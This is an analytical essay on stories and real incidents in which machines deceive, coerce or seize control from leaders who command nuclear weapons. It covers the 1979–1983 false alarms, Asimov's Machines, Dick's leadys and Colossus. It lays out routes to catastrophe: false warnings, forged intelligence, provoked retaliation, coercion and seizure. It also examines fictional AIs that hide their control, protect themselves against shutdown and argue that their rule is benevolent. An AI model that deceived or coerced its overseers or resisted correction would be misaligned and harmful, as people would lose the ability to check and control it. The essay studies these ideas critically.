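# Stories in which AI manipulates leaders into nuclear war, and what they assume about machine motives

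## How a nuclear launch is decided, and how a machine could corrupt the decision

Since 1950, novelists, film-makers and game designers have imagined machines that deceive, provoke or threaten the people who control nuclear weapons. More recently, AI researchers and military analysts have written similar scenarios to inform policy. In some stories, a computer shows generals an attack that is not happening. In others, it fires one country's missiles and relies on the other country's retaliation to complete the destruction. In a few of the oldest, the machine lies to keep the peace. Nearly all of these plots depend on the fact that real leaders would have very little time to decide on a nuclear launch and would rely on instruments for almost everything they know.

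### Deterrence and the thirty-minute clock

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making retaliation credible, since a government that expects to be destroyed in return has little reason to strike first. Missiles in fixed silos are the weak point because an enemy can locate and destroy them, so American planners keep an option called *launch under attack*. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, defines it as firing land-based missiles after Russia has launched its own but before the Russian missiles destroy their targets, about thirty minutes later. In a *pre-emptive strike*, one side attacks first because it believes the other is about to. A machine could corrupt the decision to launch under attack by falsifying the warning, or the decision to pre-empt by misleading leaders about the enemy's intentions.

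The option has had critics from the start. In 1979, Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify a rapid launch, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, an essay on the nuclear thriller *A House of Dynamite*, argues that a president could wait to find out who had fired, because by his count four or five American submarines at sea carry about 950 warheads that an attacker cannot reach. The silos nonetheless create what he calls "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure.

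The times below come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), in which Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out how the half hour would go if Russia fired first.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust and alert the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
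| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room transmits the order |
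| 20–22 | Crews authenticate it, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

The warning comes from satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars, which later track the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes this double check as a fundamental feature of the design. In Blair's timeline, though, the radar data arrive only after the president's briefing has begun, so the deliberation may start based on satellite data alone.

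NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, then has to judge whether the signals indicate a real attack. It cannot set its sensors to ignore everything doubtful, because it might then miss a real launch. According to the military's own 2011 rules, quoted in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences of duty officers in 1979 and another 78 about detections that possibly threatened North America. The next level was a "threat assessment conference" of more senior people, and the highest was a "missile attack conference" with the president, which nobody had ever convened at the time of their report.

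Under the current procedure, the president would join an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They can advise, but only the president can order a launch. According to Blair, most of them would listen in silence unless the president asked for their views, and some might not join in time. Blair's chart gives the president about seven minutes to decide, while Lewis estimates two or three at best. Both figures are estimates of something that has never happened, and a missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. In October 1979, a falling rocket body picked up by radar was mistaken for such a missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom, woken at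 four in the morning, was left to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

Events move quickly after the decision, and the launch order is only about half as long as a tweet. The crews who receive it check that its codes are genuine, but they cannot check whether the reasons behind it are good. Nobody can recall the order once it has gone out. Blair mentions in a footnote an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

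### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, showing more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches or missiles. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

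Other accounts are less reassuring. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints a recollection by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, of what Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had told him. Odom rang Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call told him that the other warning systems showed nothing. By then fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. According to a later National Security Archive headline, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded eight minutes afterwards that an "Attack Was Underway". That is hard to reconcile with the six minutes given by Brown, whose memorandum was meant to reassure. The investigators never established the cause. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's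 commander, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had erred.

A faulty chip caused the alarms of the following June. NORAD constantly sent its other command posts a filler message to check that the lines were open, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June 1980 the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Twelve minutes into the episode, the Pentagon's screen also showed missiles, first 200 and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed none. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines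 again.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers did not believe what they saw: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts. Brown told Carter much the same in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), adding that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start. He also admitted that his confidence in the computers had weakened.

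The senators considered this a success because people had corrected the machinery's error. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, was less impressed after going through the documents minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called the more senior conference 24 minutes after the first false reading, when every command post already thought the data was wrong. The senators describe this as a way of closing the incident, which Podvig finds too generous. In his view, the officers gave a great deal of weight to a screen of random numbers that their own sensors contradicted, and having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He asks the reader to imagine a sophisticated AI assessment on that screen instead. A call to NORAD might not settle much if NORAD did not know how the assessment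 was produced. The senators' main conclusion holds, since nobody in June 1980 came close to launching a missile, but the timeline supports Podvig's point that people are slow to let go of a warning they already doubt.

The Soviet case is the most famous, and the popular version overstates it. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker that checked warnings from a new satellite system. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), a panel lit up with "LAUNCH", and the computer rated the report's reliability as high. More reports followed, five in all, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's training told him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and neither radar nor telescope confirmed the reports. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight probably caused the error. According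 to calculations in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite, the sun and an American missile field were aligned at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

Podvig, whom Korducki interviewed, thinks Petrov did not prevent a war. Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, several layers of officers stood between Petrov and any decision to launch, and the Soviet leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before firing. Podvig still calls Petrov's decision brave, because the Soviets were proud of their computers and Petrov was contradicting one.

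In all these alarms, there was reason for doubt because either a second instrument detected nothing or the apparent attack was too odd to be real. The faults were accidental, so nothing had been done to make the warnings convincing. A machine trying to deceive officers would also have to fake the radar tracks and invent an attack that looked the way they expect one to look.

### Five routes to catastrophe

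Two films of 1964 show an older pattern, in which machines contribute to nuclear disaster without having aims of their own or lying to anyone. In Sidney Lumet's *Fail-Safe*, a technical fault sends American bombers an attack order, and the crews, trained to disregard spoken recalls, fly on to Moscow. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged general sends the bombers, and a Soviet "doomsday machine" then ends life on the planet's surface, as it was designed to do after any nuclear attack. The doomsday machine has a partial counterpart in Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s that the National Security Archive likens to it. If contact with the leadership failed and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a bunker could set off a largely automatic retaliation.

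Once the machine does have an aim, or serves somebody who has one, it can reach nuclear war by at least five routes.

A *false warning* is fake evidence of an attack, shown to the people who would respond to one. It enters at the top of Blair's table, through the satellites, the radars or the screens that combine their data, and the time pressure then helps the deceiver.

*Fabricated intelligence* is invented evidence of an enemy's plans or acts, presented to leaders as fact, such as a forged order to mobilise or an intercepted conversation that never took place. It doesn't require false signs of a missile launch. The American rules that Hayes analyses include a category of warning that may come hours, days or longer before hostilities, usually from intelligence sources, and a forgery would fit this category. The natural result is a pre-emptive strike. Leaders have more time to check a forgery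 than a missile warning, but fewer instruments to check it with.

In *provoked retaliation*, the machine strikes one state with real missiles so that the state's counterattack destroys another. The radar and satellite readings are accurate and consistent, and the leaders are wrong only about who attacked them. Strategists use the term *catalytic war* for a war between two states that is set off by a third party, in this case the machine.

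*Coercion* is an open threat to use the weapons unless people obey. *Seizure* is taking control of the weapons, so that no human decision is needed. The two often go together, because the machine can't carry out its threat without weapons it can fire. A forged launch order, like those Blair's exercise produced by accident, is close to seizure because it would bypass the president, although it would work by fooling the crews.

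Manipulation here means getting people to decide something by controlling what they see, hear or fear, rather than taking the decision from them. False warnings and fabricated intelligence clearly qualify. Provoked retaliation qualifies in part, because the machine has to seize some weapons first, but the leaders who shoot back make their own decision based on a view of events that the machine shaped. Seizure does not qualify. Coercion is better treated separately. It works on fear and leaves people some choice, but the victims know who is threatening them and with what, and a leader who gives in to a real threat has not been fooled.

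The distinction matters because people tend to blur it when they remember these stories. In several of the best-known ones, including the *Terminator* films and *Colossus*, the machine relies much more on seizure or coercion than on persuasion. This report therefore discusses them alongside the true cases of deception, and also includes written scenarios, which, unlike the films, are presented as realistic. For each story, it is necessary to establish what the machine is trying to achieve, what evidence the leaders have, why they believe it, and what, if anything, stops the war.

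## Asimov and Philip K. Dick, whose machines deceive leaders to keep the peace

In several early stories, machines mislead leaders to prevent a war. Like the officers watching NORAD's screens, these leaders know the outside world mainly through what machines tell them. But their machines mean well, or at least the authors invite readers to think so.

### Asimov's Machines and their small mistakes

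"The Evitable Conflict" is the last of the linked stories in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), whose robots must obey three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

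The Laws are also a theory of motive. A robot has no ambitions of its own, puts people's safety above everything and values its own survival least. Susan Calvin, the book's recurring "robopsychologist", has the job of tracing robots' strange behaviour back to these rules. Googe (2017), in a thesis that treats the Laws as an ethical framework, notes that Asimov still believed after the Second World War that technology could help prevent conflict.

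The story takes place in 2052. Four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the world, plan the global economy. They have ended unemployment and famine. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, believes they have ended war too, because it no longer matters who owns the factories when everyone runs them as the Machines advise. The Machines can't force anyone to obey, but people follow their advice because it works.

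Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is short of its target and a food plant in Tientsin is laying people off. An article on Asimov and AI that opens with this story describes the Machines as starting to glitch (Deseret News, 2026), and Byerley sees it the same way. The errors are minor, but he fears that people will lose faith in the Machines and go back to fighting each other, and he calls the errors a possible "first step towards the final war".

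His engineers can't check the Machines. Mathematicians designed one electronic brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeated this for ten steps, until no human could follow the result. Byerley therefore puts the steel problem to the Machine itself, along with its original answer and the surplus that followed. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He also visits the four regional governors, who all have innocent explanations. The governor in Shanghai points out that waste is still below a tenth of one per cent of turnover, although it was nearer a thousandth in the Machine's first years. The governor in Ottawa rules out false data, because a Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit with its other data.

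Byerley concludes that people must be ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose. Several of those involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from computers. Byerley plans to outlaw the Society and to bar anyone who won't sign an oath from executive and technical posts, though he admits this would restrict some civil liberties.

Calvin tells Byerley that disobedience can't mislead the Machines, because they treat it as more data. A Machine that knows how far an executive tends to depart from its advice can skew the advice so that he ends up doing the right thing anyway. The errors must therefore be deliberate. Byerley had taken the Society's presence at every failure as proof of sabotage, but Calvin points out that its members have all come off badly, and concludes that the Machines have been arranging their failures.

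Her explanation depends on a change to the First Law. Because the Machines work for everyone, she reasons that for them the law has become that no Machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. In later novels Asimov gave robots a similar rule and called it the Zeroth Law. Economic disruption harms humanity, she argues, and losing the Machines would cause the worst disruption, so they must protect themselves. Since the Society threatens them, they ease its members out of influential jobs and hurt each of them as little as possible.

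This extends the law's protection to a larger group, but it also weakens the protection of individuals. The original First Law would presumably stop a robot from ruining an engineer's career, whereas the new version allows it if enough other people benefit. Self-preservation, which the Third Law ranked last, becomes the Machines' first concern. It is now an *instrumental goal*, one they pursue because it helps them reach another goal. No engineer gave it this role, and nobody decided to rewrite the law.

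The Machines keep their control secret because of the same law. Calvin thinks people would be unhappy and humiliated to learn that they no longer direct their own future, and the Machines must not make them unhappy. People might also resist. If the best society turned out to be pastoral or divided into castes, she says, the Machines would have to lead people there without telling them. Secrecy also has a practical use that Calvin doesn't mention, since the Society's members would be harder to dislodge if they knew the Machines were doing it.

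The method is also crueller than Calvin makes it sound. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the Mexican Canal, lost his position after a cave-in. When his employers ran his data through the Machine again, it gave a different answer from the one he had used. Villafranca swore that he had followed its first answer faithfully. The regional governor dismissed this as what anyone in his position would say, especially an enemy of the Machines. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was telling the truth, and the Machine had given him a bad answer, then a good one that made him look incompetent or dishonest.

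### The war that Dick's robots invented

In Philip K. Dick's 1953 story *The Defenders*, robots are still reporting a nuclear war eight years after it stopped. The Americans and the Soviets moved underground when the bombing began, leaving robots called leadys to fight on the poisoned surface. The people below build weapons and send them up, and the leadys send down photographs, films, air samples and war news. Taylor, an American war planner, reads over breakfast that Moscow has been heavily bombed again and feels proud of his part in it.

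The leadys on both sides stopped fighting as soon as the humans left. They destroy each weapon as it arrives, and they have repaired San Francisco. The ruins Taylor's wife saw on her screen are a tabletop model in a building where leadys produce war news and make sure every item agrees with the others. In the terms used so far, the leadys use *fabricated intelligence* to cover up a *seizure*. The generals still believe they are running a war, but no weapon on the surface will fire on their orders.

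The humans discover the fraud because the leadys forgot to fake their own radioactivity. Security officers sometimes bring a leady down for questioning and sit behind a lead wall to avoid its radiation. Commander Franks short-circuits one of these leadys by handing it a metal plate, and soldiers run a radiation counter over its body. It is dented and blackened, as expected after time on the surface, but it isn't radioactive. It is the second such leady he has found, and he decides to go up and look. A bulletin then announces an enormous Soviet attack, which he and his colleagues take for another fake. At the top, the leadys insist that the party's protective suits will last only fifty minutes. The soldiers open fire, destroy most of the leadys' ruling council and wait for the sun to rise. They hear a rooster, then see woods and farms.

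Asimov's governor in Ottawa had said that a false figure could get past a Machine only if it was part of a consistent whole. Dick's leadys built a consistent deception, but a single measurement from outside their system exposed it. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 learned that their displays were wrong in a similar way, from sensors that the fault had not affected.

The leadys justify their deception with a theory of history. Before carrying on the war, they asked what it was for and found that it served only human emotional needs. In their view, an ageing culture turns its hatred on an outside enemy to avoid tearing itself apart. They think humanity is one step away from a single world culture, but that people need to believe the war is continuing until the hatred wears out. If people learned the truth too early, they would start fighting again.

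Franks proves them right within minutes. He takes two colleagues aside and points out that the Soviets have been tricked too and don't know it yet, so a hundred good men could take back control and win. The ordinary soldiers, who have taken off their helmets and are admiring the trees, seem less keen. But the leadys have already switched from deceiving this party to holding it by force. They have melted the tunnel shut behind the Americans, as they did to a Soviet party months earlier, so it makes no difference what anyone wants. The Americans end up joining the stranded Russians in a village.

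### A war computer that nobody believed

Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) has no deceiving machine. Earth has just defeated an enemy from the star Deneb, and a giant computer called Multivac seems to deserve the credit. Then three of the men most closely involved confess to one another. Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) recounts that the chief programmer, Henderson, thought the data going into Multivac was corrupt, so he adjusted it by intuition until it "looked right". Jablonsky, who interpreted the output, knew that Multivac was malfunctioning and adjusted the results as well. According to Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023), he had felt unable to speak up about the faults. Swift, who made the final decisions, didn't trust what reached him either, and he flipped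 a coin when a decision was especially hard.

Freedman (2024), in *Dystopian Visions*, has some sympathy for the two technicians, Henderson and Jablonsky. He allows for human adjustment in his own spreadsheets because he thinks people sometimes need to use common sense. That is a fair defence of overriding a computer, but Henderson and Jablonsky did it in secret. Each hid a problem from the next man in the chain, so nobody could check whether the corrections helped, and all three men let others credit Multivac.

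The story warns against judging a machine's influence by its reputation. Earth appears to have handed its war over to a computer, but a hostile Multivac could have lied throughout without changing any of Swift's hardest decisions. Earth's victory doesn't show that the men's intuition was good either, since the last step was a coin toss.

### Telling a benevolent deceiver from a hostile one

Calvin's evidence that the Machines mean well is weaker than it appears. Their critics have lost influence, the Machines refuse to explain why, and, as EBSCO's summary of the story puts it, they have made themselves indispensable. A machine that wanted power for its own sake would do the same. Because the evidence fits both explanations equally well, it should not make Byerley any surer of the Machines' motives. The harm has been small so far, but that doesn't show good intentions either, because a patient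 enemy would also avoid drawing attention.

Calvin relies on the First Law to govern machines whose design no human can follow any longer. She admits that she is guessing from a lifetime's experience with robots. When Byerley asks how the world can take a chance on her being right, she answers that it must. Her theory of motive makes the problem worse. Because she attributes everything a robot does to concern for people, any harm can be explained as preventing a greater one. Her theory also leaves Byerley unable to recognise a real fault, since a broken Machine's wrong answers would look just like deliberate ones.

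The machine's own assurances wouldn't settle the matter. Colossus, the defence computer that rules by nuclear threat, also claims to bring peace.

Dick gives his characters better evidence of the machines' motives. The leadys have kept the streets clean and the water mains working for owners who have been away for eight years, which an enemy would have little reason to do. They also let the soldiers destroy them without firing back. Franks explains that their builders made them unable to attack humans, but a hostile machine could fake such restraint only by accepting its own destruction. However, people get this evidence only by getting past the deception, which the leadys did everything they could to prevent. The leadys do intend the hoax to end, so the people they fooled will eventually be able to judge it. Asimov's Machines have no such plan. Calvin expects them to rule for all time, with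 people still guessing at their motives.

There is still a serious case for being ruled this way. Byerley says that each age had wars that seemed inevitable until the issue behind them faded, and that nuclear weapons meant humanity might not survive the next round. Compared with that, a few ruined careers are a small harm. Calvin adds that people never controlled their future, because they were always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war. The leadys can point out that no American soldier has died in almost eight years. LitCharts' study guide to *The Evitable Conflict* describes the Machines as more ethical than people because they are bound to protect humanity as a whole, though it acknowledges that people have lost control of them.

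I think the objection about consent is harder to answer than the one about harm. Calvin concedes that nobody knows what the ultimate good of humanity is, then leaves the choice to the Machines, even if they choose a caste system. The leadys keep two nations underground because of a theory about how cultures mature. Taylor's wife says that they are dying slowly, "like vermin in the ground". If the theory is wrong, those years were wasted, and nobody underground could dispute it. Secrecy is also dangerous. Because the Machine wouldn't explain itself, Byerley saw a conspiracy and nearly banned a political movement. Calvin thinks the Machines would have obstructed him, but that is also a guess.

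Asimov goes further and hints that Byerley is himself a robot. In "Evidence", the story before this one, Calvin argues that a robot would make an ideal ruler because it would be incapable of tyranny or corruption. She adds that it would have to leave office after a decent term, without letting people find out that a robot had governed them. She believes that Byerley was one, and that he had his body destroyed so that nobody could prove it. When the narrator is horrified, she asks what difference it would make. But the voters might have wanted a say in whether a machine governed them.

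Asimov later gave the doubters a stronger voice. In "The Life and Times of Multivac", a 1975 story reprinted in Creative Computing (1976), one character defends Multivac's rule because people now live long, secure and happy lives, and another replies that they live worthlessly. Noreen, who calls the arrangement slavery, wants people to run the farms, mines and factories themselves, even if they do it less well at first. Under Multivac's ethics, nothing may stand in the way of human happiness, and nothing could increase it more than accepting Multivac. The argument is circular, because Multivac's idea of what is good for people already includes its own rule. This time the humans keep secrets too. A man named Bakst works hard to earn Multivac's good will, and he talks openly with Noreen only while the machine is distracted.

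## Colossus, the defence computer that rules by nuclear threat

Colossus announces its power to the whole world and kills people who resist, whereas Asimov's Machines and Dick's leadys hide their power so that people will keep cooperating. It first appeared in *Colossus* (1966), a novel by D. F. Jones, who was a naval commander in the Second World War according to his publisher, Hachette Australia. Joseph Sargent adapted the story for film as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). In both, an American president gives the computer permanent control of the country's nuclear weapons, and it uses them to make itself ruler of the world. It has little need to trick the president, because he gave it the weapons before it made any demands.

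### The handover and the ultimatum

*Overview — Colossus* (2019), an article on the design blog Sci-fi Interfaces, transcribes the press conference at which the film's president explains the system. Colossus will study the intelligence it receives, decide "if an attack is about to be launched upon us" and respond with whatever weapons it considers appropriate. It would therefore take over nearly every step in Blair's timetable, including the president's decision. The words "about to be" also allow a pre-emptive strike. Once the machine is running, "no human being can touch Colossus", according to a line from the novel quoted by Kirkus Reviews in 1967. It sits deep in the Rocky Mountains, and in the film it has its own reactor and a barrier of radiation.

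Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, has misgivings in the novel. When a colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, he replies that non-scientists should have to read it (Dellinger, 2019, *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*). In the film, he starts out proud and confident.

Colossus soon reports that the Soviets have built their own defence computer, called Guardian. In the film, the CIA had seen signs of a large project but didn't know what it was, so the machine's first warning is true and gives the president better intelligence than his spies had. Colossus then asks for a link to Guardian, and the president agrees, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour and move on to a language that no human can read. Both governments cut the link because they worry that the machines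 are trading military secrets.

The machines demand that the leaders reconnect them. When the leaders refuse, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. In the film, the Americans reconnect Colossus in time for it to shoot down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets reconnect their machine too late, and the American missile destroys an oil complex in Siberia and a nearby town. In the novel, both governments give in and the machines destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands.

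Although American and Soviet missiles are in the air, this is *coercion* rather than *provoked retaliation*. The leaders know who fired and why, and they no longer control any missiles with which to retaliate. The strike on Siberia is a clumsy example of coercion. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that the Soviets said they were trying to reconnect Guardian and ran out of time. Killing people who are trying to obey can't make them obey faster, although it does make the next threat easier to believe.

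Colossus needs people, even though it doesn't have to seize the American arsenal. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, the film's Colossus can launch its missiles but relies on humans to retarget them, install its cameras and microphones, build it a voice and kill its opponents. When it decides that Forbin's Soviet counterpart, Kuprin, is no longer useful, it threatens Moscow with a missile, and Soviet agents kill him.

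### The humans do most of the lying

After the Siberian strike, the American government announces that a missile went off course during a test and destroyed itself. The Soviet government blames a meteorite for the destruction of the town. Both governments hide from the public that their defence computers have started giving them orders.

They also lie to the machine. In the film, Forbin slips away to Rome to meet Kuprin, and his staff at first hide this from Colossus. Once Colossus has him under constant surveillance, Forbin claims that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and that they need some nights without cameras. She uses these visits to carry messages between him and the resistance. The programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and Colossus has those responsible executed. Meanwhile, the two governments secretly start replacing the warheads' triggers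 with fakes, which they expect to take three years. Colossus then orders them to aim their missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, and they celebrate because this gives them an excuse to work faster.

Colossus has been watching the whole time, and during its first broadcast to the world it detonates two of the missiles, one in each country. In the novel, Colossus sets off a tampered warhead in its silo and then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

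Colossus's one important deception is its silence about the sabotage, and Sci-fi Interfaces criticises it for letting the humans believe they had won. The silence counts as manipulation, because the governments carried on with their plan thinking nobody had noticed. But Colossus used it to set up a punishment, not to persuade anyone to start a war. Colossus also keeps its conversations with Guardian private, but the humans know they can't read them.

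Colossus is blunt about its demands and threats, telling the world, "Obey me and live or disobey and die." It has to be, because a threat can influence only people who hear it and believe it. Colossus therefore becomes more powerful as more people learn of its threats, unlike Asimov's Machines, which would lose much of their influence if everyone knew what they were doing.

### Why the president wants a machine he can't overrule

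Sci-fi Interfaces finds most of the plot believable, except that the engineers would build Colossus without an off switch. *Colossus*, an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, finds the film's president bizarrely complacent. In a piece also titled *Colossus*, the newsletter writer wonro suggests that both governments believed the technocrats who told them everything would be fine.

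Deterrence gives the president a better reason. Once an attack has come, retaliating may save nobody, so an enemy might gamble that the president would hesitate, or would die before giving the order. A computer inside a mountain, with its own weapons and no fear of the consequences, makes that gamble much riskier. It deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so the president tells the whole world. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine deters nobody because the Soviets have kept it secret.

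An off switch would weaken the threat, because an enemy could pressure whoever controlled it or send a spy to find it. The worry is plausible in the novel, where Fisher, one of Forbin's senior mathematicians, works for the Soviets.

The qualities that stop the Soviets from bombing, frightening or switching off Colossus would equally stop the Americans, but the president thinks of them only as protection against an enemy. He also gives up more control than deterrence requires. He could convince the Soviets that an attack would bring retaliation without letting the machine decide what counts as a reason to fire. The Soviet Perimeter system, despite its automation, left that decision to officers in a bunker.

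The president also argues that Colossus has no emotions and can't act in a fit of temper, but the real false alarms had little to do with temper. A computer that read the sensors directly might have avoided NORAD's display errors, though it might have done worse than Petrov, who had to doubt the satellite itself.

Nobody in the film seems to have checked how well Colossus works before relying on it. *Colossus (1970)* (2022), a review on a University of Sydney blog, jokes that the contractor switches the machine on without any beta testing. Sci-fi Interfaces finds only one piece of evidence of its abilities before the link: Colossus switched to a backup when a satellite lost power, which is basic automation. It later produces new physics, but this is little evidence of its judgement in a crisis.

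### From preventing war to ruling the world

Colossus claims that it is only doing its job. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it says in its broadcast, and it adds that it has succeeded. Its case for taking over can be laid out as follows:

1. Colossus must prevent war.
2. People start wars, so Colossus must control people.
3. It can't control them if they disconnect or disarm it, so it must prevent both.
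4. Some people will resist, and killing them will save more lives than it costs.
5. Colossus should therefore govern everyone and decide how they live.

The opening premise already goes beyond the job the president described. He said Colossus would defend America and its allies, and that "it cannot act at all so long as there is no threat". A machine with that job could deter the Soviets and otherwise leave the world alone. The merger with Guardian might explain part of the change, since a combined machine that has to defend both superpowers has good reason to stop them fighting each other, but it doesn't explain why Colossus also wants to control everyone else. The Dissolve's *Part Eight* describes a computer that can't tell the spirit of its mission from the letter, which would make this a *literal goal*. That reading works only if the designers told it to prevent all war.

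It is a big step from preventing war to controlling people. Cynthia C. Scott, writing in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, accepts that step, arguing that Colossus must be able to control humanity because humanity is the main source of war. But once the merged machine holds both arsenals, it could prevent a nuclear war between the superpowers by refusing to fire. To justify doing more than that, it has to assume that its job includes preventing every other kind of war and that milder methods would fail.

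Colossus has reason to protect itself and control the missiles even if it has no desire to rule, because both help it carry out its mission. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that Forbin's team did nothing to guard against these *instrumental goals*.

To justify its killing, Colossus must assume that it is right to sacrifice some people to save a larger number. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, war has killed between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that thinks in numbers might accept a million deaths to prevent another billion. However, the calculation also needs a reliable forecast of the wars that would otherwise happen, and Colossus never provides one. It also doesn't show that threats would work better than cooperation, which it barely tries.

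The last step is the hardest to explain by a goal of peace. Colossus promises to end famine and disease, and it could argue that these cause wars. But it also wants a larger computer complex, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film, where 500,000 people would have to be moved. It plans new machines devoted to truth and knowledge, and it predicts that Forbin will come to love it. This suggests either a second goal, such as improving humanity, or a desire to rule. SF Encyclopedia takes the second view, saying that Colossus develops "ambitions of its own".

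Jones's two sequels, which Dellinger summarises, complicate that view. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), the machine runs cruel experiments to learn about human emotion. One tests whether an artist will die trying to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. The experiments have no obvious connection to preventing war. But when Forbin and his allies follow instructions from Mars and wipe the machine's memory, they learn that it had been preparing to defend Earth against the Martians. They have to reactivate it in *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), and it stays on as humanity's guardian until people can learn to guard themselves. A machine that wanted power for its own sake would have no reason to accept that limit. Jones seems to have ended up believing in Colossus's good intentions, though by then it had killed a great many people.

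### Whether the machine's peace is worth having

Matheson (1992), in *Marcuse, Ellul, and the Science-Fiction Film*, traces the desire for control to Forbin. Forbin orders Markham to join the sham affair without asking her, and Matheson sees the same cold reasoning in the way Colossus imprisons Forbin. Forbin and Colossus both believe that a stable society needs absolute rules and that they have the right to impose them. The machine's apparent sincerity disturbs Matheson most. He compares its surveillance to Michel Foucault's account of perfect discipline, in which a single gaze sees everything. He likens its government to what the philosopher Herbert Marcuse called "total administration". Marcuse hoped that technology would eventually free people from such a system, but Matheson thinks the film rules this out.

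This would explain Colossus's will to rule, which it would have inherited from its designer, Forbin. But a different team built Guardian, the Soviet machine, and it behaves in much the same way. Perhaps Guardian's designer, Kuprin, thought like Forbin, or perhaps any machine with that job and those weapons would have done the same.

The University of Southern California essay interprets the two computers as children of the post-war generation who rebel against their parents and solve the Cold War on their own terms. It says Colossus destroys Guardian, but in the film they merge. Its main criticism is that the scientists escape blame, as if the takeover followed naturally from the automation that kept the American war machine running in Vietnam. This is fair, because Colossus could threaten nobody until people gave it missiles and removed every means of stopping it.

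Sci-fi Interfaces makes the best case for Colossus. It argues that people have ignored clear evidence about climate change, so a superior intelligence might conclude that facts alone won't make them act. Colossus may think it right to coerce humanity, just as we think it right to drag a toddler away from a busy road. If it did abolish war, the long-term gain would be enormous.

The article still opposes Colossus's rule, partly because real governments avoided nuclear war without a dictator. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the world may have been lucky. The article also argues, more convincingly, that a humane machine would have explained what it foresaw and why it was so sure, as a parent would explain to the toddler afterwards. Parents also expect the toddler to grow up, whereas the film's Colossus never promises that people will outgrow its control.

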